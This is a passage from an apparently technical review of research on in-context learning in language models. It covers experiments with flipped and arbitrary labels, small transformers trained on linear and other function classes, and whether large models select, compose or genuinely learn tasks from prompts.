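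Liu tested labels that were meaningless and followed no rule, putting one of five nonsense words, such as "vex" or "orb", after each description of an animal. Four models gave these five words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability for the next answer, and gave the correct answer, "dog", less than 0.2%. Liu regards this as inconsistent with Xie's Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing about the task from assorted nonsense. But the prompt does contain evidence about the answers. If eight descriptions in a row are followed by nonsense words and none by an animal's name, any sensible learner should expect more nonsense. The result does show that a prompt can fix the vocabulary of the answers without supplying a rule for choosing among them.

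### Flipped labels

Finally, suppose that every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". For the warm, funny film, recognition now leads to the answer "positive" and learning leads to "negative". Flipped labels are a harder test than abstract ones because a model has to set aside what the words mean as well as learn the pairing.

Lu and colleagues flipped the labels in two-way classification tasks, using sixteen examples of each class, and scored the answers against the true labels. Small models barely changed. One large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. (The paper gives the model as text-davinci-002, while Wei and Zhou (2023), two of its authors, give it as code-davinci-002 in a summary on Google's research blog.)

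To score 22.5%, a model has to tell favourable texts from unfavourable ones most of the time and then give the opposite label. If the model always chose one of the two labels, 77.5% of its answers matched the flipped ones. A model that ignored the examples would have stayed near 90%, and one that was merely confused by the contradiction would have guessed and scored about 50%. On the 600 test items that Lu's team used, a guesser would nearly always score between 45% and 55%.

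When every label in the examples was wrong, the accuracy of even the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about 50%. The examples had weakened the usual meaning of the labels but had not replaced it with the reversed meaning.

Lu's team concluded that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with scale. For the OpenAI models, the effect of scale is hard to separate from differences in training because the company hadn't published the sizes of its later models. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three versions differ only in size. With all labels flipped, its accuracy fell to as low as 31%.

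Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp division by size. They found that smaller models could also follow flipped labels better than chance, but with less confidence than they followed correct ones. This gap remained even when the context window held as many examples as it could, and by then adding examples made little further difference. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped at first, but the advantage disappeared as examples accumulated. The team concluded that examples cannot remove the effect of preferences from pretraining.

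They also switched the rule halfway through a prompt. After equal numbers of correct and flipped examples, the models tended to follow whichever kind came last, whereas an ideal learner would weigh both halves equally. The researchers warned people who hope to align models through prompts that an instruction may be too weak to override a tendency from pretraining, and that a user's later text may override the instruction.

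The effect of pretraining may not be permanent when prompts can hold more examples. Agarwal's team used a model with a much longer context window than those in Kossen's experiments. They asked it to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but rotated the labels in the examples so that each took on the meaning of another. Accuracy was poor at first, but with hundreds of examples it approached the level reached with ordinary labels. The plateau in Kossen's experiments was therefore not a limit for all models, although it may have been one for the models and prompt lengths tested there.

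Bigelow and colleagues repeated the rotated-label test in their study of personas. The language model needed far more examples to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt a persona such as a narcissist's. Yet the same formula described both changes. It adds a prior to the evidence from the examples, with each further example counting for less. For the rotated labels, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour across different numbers of examples and strengths of steering. The slow change is consistent with a very low prior for the rotated meaning.

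### Training changes how much the labels count

Post-training can make a model rely more on the ordinary meanings of words. Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. But it was worse at following flipped labels. Its accuracy against the correct labels never fell below chance, even when every label in the prompt was wrong.

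These results are compatible because the instructions and answers in Flan-PaLM's training used words in their normal senses. A model could learn from them both to pay attention to examples and that "positive" always means positive. Only the attention to examples mattered when the labels were nonsense, but the model's stronger attachment to normal meanings outweighed it when the labels were flipped. Today's assistants have all had some form of post-training, so results for models with only pretraining may overstate how easily a prompt can redefine a word for an assistant.

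Another kind of training can weaken the attachment again. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets whose labels they had replaced with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters. They also left out the instructions, so the model could infer each task only from the pairings of inputs and labels. They then tested it on tasks that weren't in either round of training.

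In the flipped-label test, the researchers also flipped the labels of the test items, so a high score meant that the model had followed the examples. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 34.0 points in the 540-billion-parameter model, even though the training contained no flipped labels. This was roughly enough to restore the ability that instruction tuning had removed. On average, though, scores rose only from well below chance to about chance. The models clearly followed the reversed meaning on some datasets but not on most.

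Wei and colleagues also saw a benefit on tasks without labels. The smallest model's average score rose by 18.2 points on a set of list puzzles, such as working out from examples that the last number must be removed. But it lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with meaningful labels. It had become better at learning from pairings but worse at using what the labels meant, while the larger models improved at both.

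So recognition and learning might compete for the same resources inside a model. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for this competition in saved copies of open models from different stages of pretraining. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract labels. They counted it as competition whenever one score rose by more than a point while the other fell by more than a point. This happened in all eight models for which they counted it, and in some of them more than half the time.

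The frequency alone is weak evidence, since two unrelated scores that fluctuate will also move in opposite directions about half the time. Models with more intense competition also tended to end up worse at ordinary in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59. This is stronger evidence, but it comes from a small set of models, and Wang and colleagues note two exceptions. They also found less intense competition in larger models of the same family, which fits Wei's finding that symbol tuning made only the smallest model worse at understanding ordinary labels.

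How much a model learns from the labels in a prompt thus depends partly on what its training rewarded. If a model can solve nearly all its training tasks from the meanings of words, training does little to make it check how inputs and labels are paired. The same prompt might then only select a task in one model but teach a new pairing to another.

### Can small recent models flip their labels?

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer tests have mostly used small open models, which researchers can run themselves. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight such models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, up to eight examples with flipped labels and concluded that the models could not flip their own labels to match.

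Krishna Kumar's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, defined as the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. If the true label for the warm, funny film is "positive", the flipped label is "negative", and no answer can be both. The rate would therefore be zero whether a model followed the flipped examples perfectly or ignored them.

With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly. With eight examples with flipped labels, its accuracy fell to 47.4%, and the other 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. That is about chance, so the model neither kept the ordinary meaning of the labels nor adopted the reversed one. We can't tell from the average whether the model was unsure about every review or had switched completely in some prompts and not at all in others.

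The trend is also evidence against a fixed limit. One flipped example lowered the model's score on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar stopped at eight, whereas Lu's team had used 32. Bigelow's team, whose main model was also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found that label flipping did occur but took many examples. Krishna Kumar's flipped-label prompts also kept the instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which most readers would take in the normal sense. The eight examples therefore had to outweigh that instruction as well as the model's prior.

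On one dataset, where the task was to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, even examples with flipped labels improved the model's accuracy, from 40.6% with no examples to 71.6% with eight. Eight correctly labelled examples raised it to 78.4%. Here the model seems to have needed help mainly with the form of the task, much as Min's team had found with earlier models.

Other recent results are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares transformers with state-space models, which carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at it. In tasks such as recognising hate speech, all the models learned flipped labels to some extent, including some with little more than a billion parameters. The models with attention gained most from additional examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*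 (2025) reports that examples alone did very badly on a flipped task about directions, in which the model had to answer "no" if a series of steps led back to the starting point. Changing the weights worked much better, and training on prompts that contained examples worked best.

These tests show that small models resist flipped labels, sometimes strongly, but they don't establish that no number of examples could overcome this resistance. They also don't show how today's largest models would behave, because earlier experiments found that size and post-training both affect the results.

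### A known task with a known swap

Someone who thinks that prompts only select can accept all these results. A large model's training data includes sentiment analysis, and it probably includes swaps too, in ciphers, games of opposites and sarcastic remarks. A flipped task might then be a known task followed by a known permutation, or rearrangement, of the labels. The examples would only need to indicate which permutation applies. Two labels have two permutations, three have six and six have 720. Even picking one of 720 takes fewer than ten bits, while the consonant rule for "zup" and "nim" took 21.

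However, this reply usually describes composition. It would describe selection only if the model had learned the swapped task as a whole during training, for instance from enough texts that called good films "negative".

Anyone making this reply also has to explain why flipping is so slow. Suppose each review has a 0.9 chance of carrying its correct label under the ordinary meaning, and a 0.9 chance of carrying the wrong one under the swapped meaning. Each flipped example then multiplies the odds in favour of the swap by 0.9/0.1, or 9. An ideal Bayesian learner that gave the swap initial odds of one in a million would favour it after seven examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had flipped only about halfway after eight. The ideal learner would be at even odds after eight examples only if its initial odds were one in 9⁸, or about one in 43 million.

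Such a low prior is possible, especially when an instruction in the prompt supports the ordinary meaning of the labels. But the model may also have updated too little on each example, as Bigelow's discount for later examples allows. Under either explanation, the model could still be selecting a label swap it already knew. The speed of learning alone therefore can't show that a model has acquired a new task, because a low prior and weak updating can make selecting a known task look like learning it from scratch.

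A better test would use a rule that is hard to describe as a familiar concept with new labels. Lu and colleagues tried one that classified lists of 16 whole numbers. The hidden rule multiplied the numbers by random weights and added up the results, and the label showed which side of a threshold the total fell on. With 16 examples of each class, the largest version of Codex, OpenAI's model for code, beat guessing by 19 points. Smaller versions beat guessing by at most 9.

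The training text probably didn't contain those weights. But the weights appear to have been positive, as were the numbers, so a list of mostly large numbers would usually be above the threshold. A model could therefore score well above chance by telling large numbers from small ones, without learning the particular weights, which makes the experiment weaker evidence of acquisition than it first seems.

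Kossen and colleagues came closer with private messages between two of them. They showed the models messages labelled with the sender and asked who had sent a new one. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have learned from pretraining how these two people wrote to each other. Every model except one small version of Falcon did better than chance, and the Llama-2 models improved with more examples and greater size. The models may have relied on familiar features such as punctuation, length or formality, but they could only have learned from the prompt which combination of those features marked each writer.

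## Can a small model learn a function outside its training?

Kossen's team could be sure that Llama-2 had not been trained on their private messages, but they couldn't rule out that it had been trained on messages by people with similar habits. Researchers who train small transformers from scratch avoid this uncertainty because they generate all the training data themselves, usually as numbers instead of words. They know every task the model was trained on, and they can often calculate what an ideal learner would answer.

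### New linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, tiny for a language model, on linear functions. A linear function multiplies each number in its input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Their inputs had 20 numbers, so

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

For every training prompt, the researchers drew 20 new coefficients from a bell curve to define a function. The prompt listed inputs with their outputs but not the coefficients, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, so it covered 32 million functions.

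They then tested the model on functions with new coefficients. Without noise, 20 pairs are just enough to determine 20 coefficients. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, has zero error after 20 pairs.

The model can't have reached this accuracy by recalling a function from training. Even the closest of the 32 million training functions would have left an error of about 0.2. When the team trained a model on only 10,000 functions, the closest one would have left an error of about 0.5, yet that model did nearly as well as the original. The coefficients must have come from the prompt, much like the consonant rule for "zup" and "nim". Training supplied a way of fitting linear functions, which according to some theories is a form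 of gradient descent inside the network.

The method had limits that least squares does not have. With 40 pairs, tripling the size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58, while tripling the coefficients raised it only to 0.03. Also with 40 pairs, the error was just 0.004 when every example input had the same pattern of plus and minus signs and the new input had a different one, so the model wasn't simply copying the output of the most similar example.

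Garg and colleagues trained other models on harder kinds of function. One of them learned new decision trees, which choose an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. After 100 examples its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for such problems. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the input numbers, the only part of the input these trees use. The transformer had an advantage because it had been trained on trees of exactly this kind.

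### How many functions does training need?

Garg's main model was trained on a new function in every prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed pool of linear functions and reused them throughout training. Each function had 8 coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples with noisy outputs.

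As with the urns in Wurgaft's later experiments, there are two ideal predictors for such a network to resemble. One keeps a list of the functions in the pool and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−S / 2σ²),

where S is the sum of the function's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better on the training functions. The other is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise, which is the best predictor for new functions drawn from the same bell curve as the pool.

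With up to about 64 functions in the pool, the transformer behaved like the stored list and did badly on new functions. As the pool grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Further training made the model more like the stored list when the pool was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Above that threshold, further training made it more like ridge regression, even though the stored list would have scored better on the training data.

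A pool of this size covers the possible functions only thinly. Doubling the number of coefficients only about doubled the threshold, but the number of functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that number. The large-pool models therefore can't have succeeded just by storing a function close to every new one.

A model above the threshold might still memorise its pool if trained for long enough. To check, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, and its threshold stayed the same. They concluded that the models were not merely underfitting (yet to fit the training data as well as they could).

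In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argued that underfitting is the explanation after all. They studied the same problem with kernel machines, simpler learners that combine fixed features of the input. As the amount of data increases, a kernel machine first answers with the average of the training functions, then works for almost any linear function, and finally memorises the pool and gets worse at new functions.

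The middle phase relies on a simple calculation: multiply each input by its output and average the results. For a function with a single coefficient of 2, the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give 2, which is the coefficient. With more coefficients the average is only roughly right, and it recovers a share of the ideal answer equal to

L / (L + d + 1)

for L examples and d coefficients. With 16 examples and 8 coefficients, that is 16/25, or 0.64. Turnbull and Simon show that this calculation is approximately a simplified version of the memorising solution, so a learner that picks up simple patterns before complicated ones finds it on the way. It is a rough model of a transformer at best, since Garg's team had tried such an average for comparison and found it far less accurate than their transformer.

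On this account, the number of training functions matters mainly because a large random pool is closer to a smooth bell curve and has fewer irregularities to memorise. Turnbull and Simon chose four functions with three coefficients each, spaced evenly so that no direction stood out. A simple network with fixed features, trained on only those four, generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised them after a billion samples.

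Turnbull and Simon also trained full transformers on pools of 256 functions, far below Raventós's threshold. With an ordinary pool, the transformer generalised at first and then memorised. With a pool of the same size adjusted to remove its kurtosis, a measure of how its extremes differ from a bell curve's, the transformer still generalised at the end of training. This is good evidence that the number of functions does not by itself determine whether a transformer generalises. But the analysis covers only linear functions with bell-curve inputs, and they leave language to future work.

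It is still unclear whether models always end up memorising their training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that a model never does so if those tasks are diverse enough. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks but falls steadily with 100. Either way, a network trained on too few tasks can learn new functions from a prompt midway through training and only choose among stored ones by the end.

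### New kinds of function

In all these experiments the new function was linear. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) went further by training models on mixtures of two families of function. The models were close to optimal at identifying which family a prompt came from, for instance whether a linear function used all 20 of its coefficients or only two.

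The models were much worse at combining families of functions. A model trained on straight lines and on waves could continue either, but its predictions became erratic when a function was the sum of a line and a wave and both parts mattered. The model failed to compose the two families, although nothing in training had rewarded adding them together. It also failed on waves of extreme frequency, though it handled moderately rare frequencies well. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

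Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested what a model does with a kind of function it wasn't trained on. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then tested each on all three. Each model's error was close to zero on its own kind of function. On another kind, given enough examples, it did about as well as the best function of its own kind fitted to the prompt. For example, when the linear model was given examples of a quadratic function, its predictions were close to those of the best linear fit.

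Suppose a prompt gives three examples of y = x², at x = −1, 0 and 1. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1. By symmetry the best line is flat, and its height is the average output, 2/3 or about 0.67:

| x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Best line | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

More examples would not rescue the line. If the inputs come from a standard bell curve, as they did in this experiment, the line settles at a height of 1 and still misses 4 by a wide margin. (Wang's linear functions had no constant term, so their best fit to this curve would be flat at zero.)

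The pattern of errors supports this reading. When the linear model was given an unfamiliar kind of function, its error rose sharply at exactly 20 examples, the number of coefficients it had to fit. Linear regression's error can spike at the same point. With as many examples as coefficients, it can fit every point even if the points don't lie on a line, but this often takes extreme coefficients. We wouldn't expect a spike there from a model that had worked out the quadratic function.

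Wang and colleagues found that training models on more linear functions, up to a million and far above Raventós's threshold, didn't improve their performance on quadratic functions or neural networks. This is compatible with Raventós's results, which came from tests on new linear functions, although Wang's team presents it as a refutation of Raventós's claim that models can learn fundamentally new tasks. The team says it doesn't deny that models can learn new instances of a familiar task, which is what Raventós tested.

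Training on more kinds of function does help a model select a suitable one. Wang and colleagues trained another transformer on all three kinds and tested it on four new ones, including cubic functions and sums of linear and quadratic functions. It did about as well as the best of the three models trained on a single kind, which was always the one trained on neural networks. This was true even for the sums, although the new model had been trained on linear and quadratic functions separately. It seems to have selected the most suitable kind of function from its training and fitted that.

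Wang and colleagues also give a theorem, for mixtures of linear tasks, that a model favours the training task with the lowest error on the prompt. Xie's Bayesian account implies much the same when the prompt's task has a prior of zero. But Wang's proof, as written, assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix xxᵀ is at least 1 for every input x. That eigenvalue is 0 for any input with more than one number, so the experiments are better evidence here than the theorem.

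### Labels that a model can look up

These findings are relevant to how large models can learn the labels "foo" and "bar" from a prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model handles such labels by finding an earlier example similar to the new one and copying its label. To do this, the model must be able to tell which examples are alike, an ability it may already have.

To test the idea, they built a task in which a hidden linear function sorted inputs into classes. Each class had an arbitrary label that changed from prompt to prompt. They trained three transformers, each on a wider range of labels than the last. Only the one with the widest range, about 1,900 possible shifts of the labels, could use labels that had never appeared in training. It therefore learned to copy unfamiliar labels by practicing with many different ones.

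They then replaced the hidden linear function with a quadratic one. The most broadly trained transformer no longer had any advantage, even though the correct label was almost always somewhere in the prompt. It could look up a label but couldn't tell which example to take it from. This suggests that a model learns abstract labels by making a familiar judgement and then looking up the matching label. That explanation also fits Lu's finding that large models couldn't learn the labels "foo" and "bar" once the words in the inputs were scrambled.

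The researchers looked for the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, which represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector of 4,096 numbers. They sampled 1,000 of these vectors and applied a random linear rule to the first 30 numbers in each vector to assign its token one of ten labels. Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance, and Llama-2-7B also failed. Both models did much better when the prompt repeated the same few token-label pairs, so that they only had to look up the answer.

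The rule might have been too hard, so Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on rules of this type, and it learned to solve them. That shows the problem is solvable after suitable training, but the comparison is not fair, because the small transformer had been trained on such rules and worked with vectors of 20 numbers instead of 4,096. The rule involves 300 random coefficients, 30 for each label, and its classes are unrelated to what the words mean. The result counts against the idea that these Llama models contain an all-purpose learner, but it leaves open whether they could learn a simpler new rule.

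In another test, Llama-3-8B had to spell its answers backwards. If the task is to name capitals, the right answer for France is "sirap". The model more often reversed the word in the question, giving the equivalent of "ecnarf". It did one familiar step, reversing a word, and left out the other, recalling the capital. Both answers require backwards spelling, so the difficulty of spelling backwards doesn't by itself explain the error, although it is easier to reverse a word that is already in the prompt.

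The language model did better at choosing between familiar judgements. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that a reader could sort by sentiment, topic or continent, and used the same three meaningless strings as labels for all three criteria. As the prompt included more examples, the model's answers increasingly followed the criterion used to label them.

### Functions from a region that training left out

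A linear function from a region that training excluded is a middle case between a new linear function and a new kind of function. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied this case using linear functions with 10 coefficients, scaled so that each function corresponded to a point on a sphere. Training covered only a cap, meaning all the points within a certain angle of a chosen pole, and the tests covered the whole sphere.

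Models trained on caps with an angle below about 120° did well only inside or near their cap. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including close to the opposite pole. An ideal Bayesian learner with the same training would fail there, because its prior gives the excluded region no weight. For a function 175° from the pole, the best it could do is choose a point on the edge of the cap, 55° away. That would leave a squared error of

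2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85,

whereas the transformer's error was low. So a prior of zero, which is a hard limit in Xie's formula, need not limit a trained network. The network got past it by not being the ideal predictor for its training data.

The models extrapolate less than the angle suggests, because a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, and Goddard and colleagues found a threshold of about 120° there too, so the models do sometimes extrapolate to a sizeable untrained region. But training had to cover most of the space. It also had to include enough functions, since models trained on very few memorised them, however widely spread they were.

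Noise in the examples raised the threshold to about 135°, and it was also about 135° when the outputs were yes-or-no labels. When the functions were small neural networks, the threshold was about 60° if the team scaled all the coefficients together and about 135° if they scaled each layer separately. They also mention another group's experiment, in which models failed when the test functions were at right angles to all the training functions. Those training functions gave the models no practice in the dimensions they would need, whereas a cap includes some variation in every dimension.

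Goddard and colleagues note that every function in their main experiment was linear, whereas Yadlowsky's team changed the form of the function. Azizian and Hasan cite both Wang's and Goddard's papers as evidence that models extrapolate to new tasks only to a limited extent.

### What counts as new?

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from the word "new":

| Study | Seen in training | New in the test | Result |
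|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Millions of linear functions | New coefficients | Nearly as accurate as least squares |
| Raventós and colleagues | A fixed pool of linear functions | New coefficients | Learned if the pool was large |
| Turnbull and Simon | A fixed pool of linear functions | New coefficients | Learned midway, often lost later |
| Goddard and colleagues | Linear functions from one region | Coefficients from outside that region | Learned if the region was large |
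| Yadlowsky and colleagues | Lines and waves | Sums of the two | Erratic |
| Wang and colleagues | One or more kinds of function | Another kind | Best fit of a familiar kind |

In the first four studies the test functions were new instances of a known class, and in the last two they belonged to a new class. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) shows how easily these cases can be confused. Its model learned to generate points resembling those in its prompt. The training points formed the outline and eyes of a face, while the test prompt's points formed a smiling mouth, which was not in the training data. The paper takes the result as evidence that the model relies on the prompt rather than on the statistics of its training data. The mouth was a new shape, but the task was still to generate more points like those in the prompt.

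The boundary of a class also depends on what the learned method can express. One of Garg's models trained only on small neural networks, yet it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. Linear functions look like a new class here. But the units in those networks output a number z if it is positive and zero otherwise, so

unit(z) − unit(−z) = z,

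and two of them can reproduce any linear function exactly. A method for fitting such networks can therefore fit linear functions too, even if training never included one. The reverse doesn't hold, because no choice of coefficients bends a straight line into a parabola.

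## Do large language models learn new tasks from context or recombine old ones?

A large language model's training text runs to trillions of tokens, and developers rarely publish it, so nobody can list the tasks it contains. Anyone who says that such a model has learned a new task has to argue that the task was not in the training text.

A counting argument suggests that a model can be given a task it did not see in training. AG News is a standard dataset for sorting news stories into four categories. If an experimenter replaces the category names with four tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sets of labels. That is far more than the number of tokens in any training text, so the model is very unlikely to have seen this version of the task. However, the argument only covers the task as a whole. The model has surely seen news stories sorted by topic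 and words used to stand in for other words.

### Three hypotheses

Li and colleagues used replacements like these to compare three accounts of in-context learning in LLaMA2: selection, composition, and the view that training gave the model a general method of learning, which it applies to the demonstrations.

LLaMA2 learned the random labels, which selection alone can't explain. With enough demonstrations, the 70-billion-parameter model did as well on film reviews and news stories as it did with ordinary labels. Even the 7-billion-parameter model scored well above chance with 32 demonstrations.

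When Li and colleagues disguised the inputs instead of the labels, the model did no better than random guessing, which scored 41%. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored about 50% after training on the same demonstrations using only how often each token occurred. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the model does not learn new tasks by running a learning algorithm.

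That claim is too strong. The regression beat guessing by only nine points, so there was little for any learner to find. A model might also first convert a review into features, such as how favourable it is, and then apply a general learning method to those features rather than to raw tokens. Such a model would learn random labels easily but fail once a disguise had removed the features. The experiment is therefore evidence only against a learner that ignores what its inputs mean.

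A further test removed the reviews. The demonstrations paired each ordinary label with a random word, and the model then had to give the word for one of those labels. A linear regression trained by gradient descent on the model's own word vectors got almost everything right. LLaMA2-70B scored 93% to 94% on the datasets with few categories but only 60% on DBpedia, which has many more. This is good evidence that the model was not running that particular regression, which some theorists had proposed. Li and colleagues add that the model and the regression did poorly on different replacements. But the regression scored 99.9% on DBpedia, so its scores hardly varied and a correlation would reveal almost nothing.

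### How would a model compose?

If a model composes, the probability of its answer is a sum over the possible intermediate results:

p(answer | review) = Σ p(answer | sentiment) · p(sentiment | review).

Suppose the new label for unfavourable reviews is "bar", and the model gives a harsh review a 0.9 probability of being negative. After the demonstrations, it gives "bar" a probability of 0.95 following a negative judgement and 0.05 following a positive one. The overall probability of "bar" is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is lower than the model's confidence in either the judgement (0.9) or the label that goes with it (0.95).

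A model that composes should do worse on the whole task when it does worse on one of the parts. Li and colleagues tested 500 random replacements and found that the better the model learned a replacement by itself, the better it tended to classify texts using that replacement, with a correlation of 0.34 to 0.42 depending on the dataset. The correlation is modest, and it could also arise without composition, because some random tokens may be hard to produce, which would lower both scores.

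The model did better with familiar replacements. On DBpedia it scored 96% when synonyms replaced the labels, 85% with antonyms and 60% with random words. Li and colleagues then built chains in which each word was a synonym of the one before, until "positive" had become "tang" and "negative" had become "or". Scores fell as the chains grew longer, though on AG News they stayed above 90%. The researchers suggest that many replacements that look arbitrary are chains of familiar steps.

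This suggestion makes the composition hypothesis hard to refute. If a few synonyms can link almost any two words, then almost any relabelling is a composition, and no result with new labels could count against the hypothesis. A simpler explanation for the falling scores is that a learner that expects related words to go together will need more evidence for a distant pair, whether or not it passes through the words in between. Li and colleagues describe their formal treatment as incomplete and "a bit more vibes-based" than they wanted.

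### Learning functions of numbers

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro tasks in which the meanings of words help less. In one task, each demonstration was a string of 20 zeros and ones followed by 20 labels showing whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. For 1 0 1 1, the labels are odd, odd, even, odd. An answer counted as correct only if all 20 labels were right, so a random guess would succeed about once in a million tries. Accuracy rose almost steadily up to 8,192 demonstrations (540,000 tokens), where it was about 36 percentage points higher than with a short prompt.

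No short prompt had achieved this, but the rule is simple. The label stays the same if the next digit is 0 and switches if it is 1, and the model has its previous label in its context. The labels were the English words "Odd" and "Even", which are a strong hint. Scoring by whole strings may also exaggerate the change. If a model gets each label right 80% of the time, independently, it gets all 20 labels right in about 1% of strings (0.8²⁰). At 95% per label, it does so in 36%. The model may have inferred early on that it had to count ones and then become more accurate at tracking the count.

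The team also trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 Medium from scratch, in a single pass over about 164,000 examples, 20 times as many as Gemini had in its prompt. It did worse than Gemini. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a long prompt can make a model perform computations analogous to gradient descent. It is at least as natural to conclude that Gemini started with relevant knowledge that the new network lacked, since gradient descent on far more data had achieved less.

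Another task comes closer to testing a rule with no familiar meaning. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* had tested models on lists of whole numbers that a hidden linear rule sorted into two classes, with 16 examples of each class. Agarwal's team extended this test to as many as 2,048 examples of each class, using lists of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. Accuracy rose well above chance, though for the longer lists it slipped slightly after 512 examples per class. Throughout, it stayed close to the accuracy of k-nearest neighbours, a standard program that here found the five most similar examples and took a majority vote of their labels.

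### Does copying the nearest example count?

A nearest-neighbour program labels a new case from the most similar examples, without inferring a rule. Suppose a pair of numbers belongs to class A if the first number is larger and to class B otherwise. The prompt contains (20, 10) labelled A, (300, 310) labelled B and (890, 920) labelled B. For the new pair (900, 895), the rule gives A. A program that copies the label of the single nearest example gives B, because (890, 920) is closest.

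It would still be odd to say that such a program already had the mapping, because its answers change with the labels in the prompt, for any rule. The consonant rule for "zup" and "nim" can be learned the same way, by finding an earlier word with the same first letter and copying its label. Training may have supplied the method of comparing and copying, but the prompt supplied everything specific to the rule. Under this report's definition, this is acquisition if only tasks count as stored parts, and composition if comparing and copying count too.

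A nearest-neighbour learner does well only on inputs close to its examples, though, which fits the first section's prediction about acquisition. It also needs a suitable measure of similarity. Numbers have a built-in measure, but for text a model has to use the one it learned in training. This would explain why the Llama models in Wang's experiments could look up a repeated token's label but could not learn a random rule for sorting tokens.

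Matching curves are only suggestive evidence that Gemini works this way, because two methods can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. A sharper test would check whether the model and the program fail on the same lists.

Prompts can also work about as well as weight training outside mathematics. Agarwal's team gave Gemini up to 997 sentences in a prompt with translations into Bemba, a Zambian language with little text online. The results were close to those from training the weights on the same sentences. For Kurdish, training the weights worked slightly better. Min holds that real learning requires gradient updates, but if a model learns some Bemba when its weights are trained on 997 sentences, it is hard to see why it learns nothing when the same sentences in a prompt produce a similar improvement. Gemini already had some ability in Bemba, so in both cases the examples added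 to what was there.

### New tasks made of familiar steps

Suppose we grant the strictest form of the selection account, in which no number of demonstrations can raise the weight of a task with a prior of zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that a model can still carry out such a task if a plan breaks it into steps that training did cover. At each step the model only has to recognise a familiar task. For a plan with K steps and N demonstrations, the error in the probability of the final answer is at most

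Σₖ (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ),

with one term for each step k. Here αₖ measures how quickly the demonstrations distinguish the right step from its rivals, βₖ covers difficulties that do not depend on N, and εₖ is the gap between the actual model and an ideal Bayesian predictor.

For a plan of five steps with α = 0.5, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, each step contributes 0.0067 + 0.01 after ten demonstrations, so the bound is about 0.08. More demonstrations can lower it toward 0.05 but no further, because they do not affect ε. If one step had an α of 0.1 instead, that step alone would contribute about 0.38. If the plan had 50 steps, the ε terms would add up to 0.5 however many demonstrations there were.

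Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is standard. Someone else also wrote the plan for their model, each demonstration shows the result of every intermediate step, and the model receives a separate prompt for each step. The person who wrote the plan therefore composes the steps, and the model makes a series of selections. Li's film-review task is harder because the prompt contains only reviews and final labels, so the model would have to find the intermediate step by itself.

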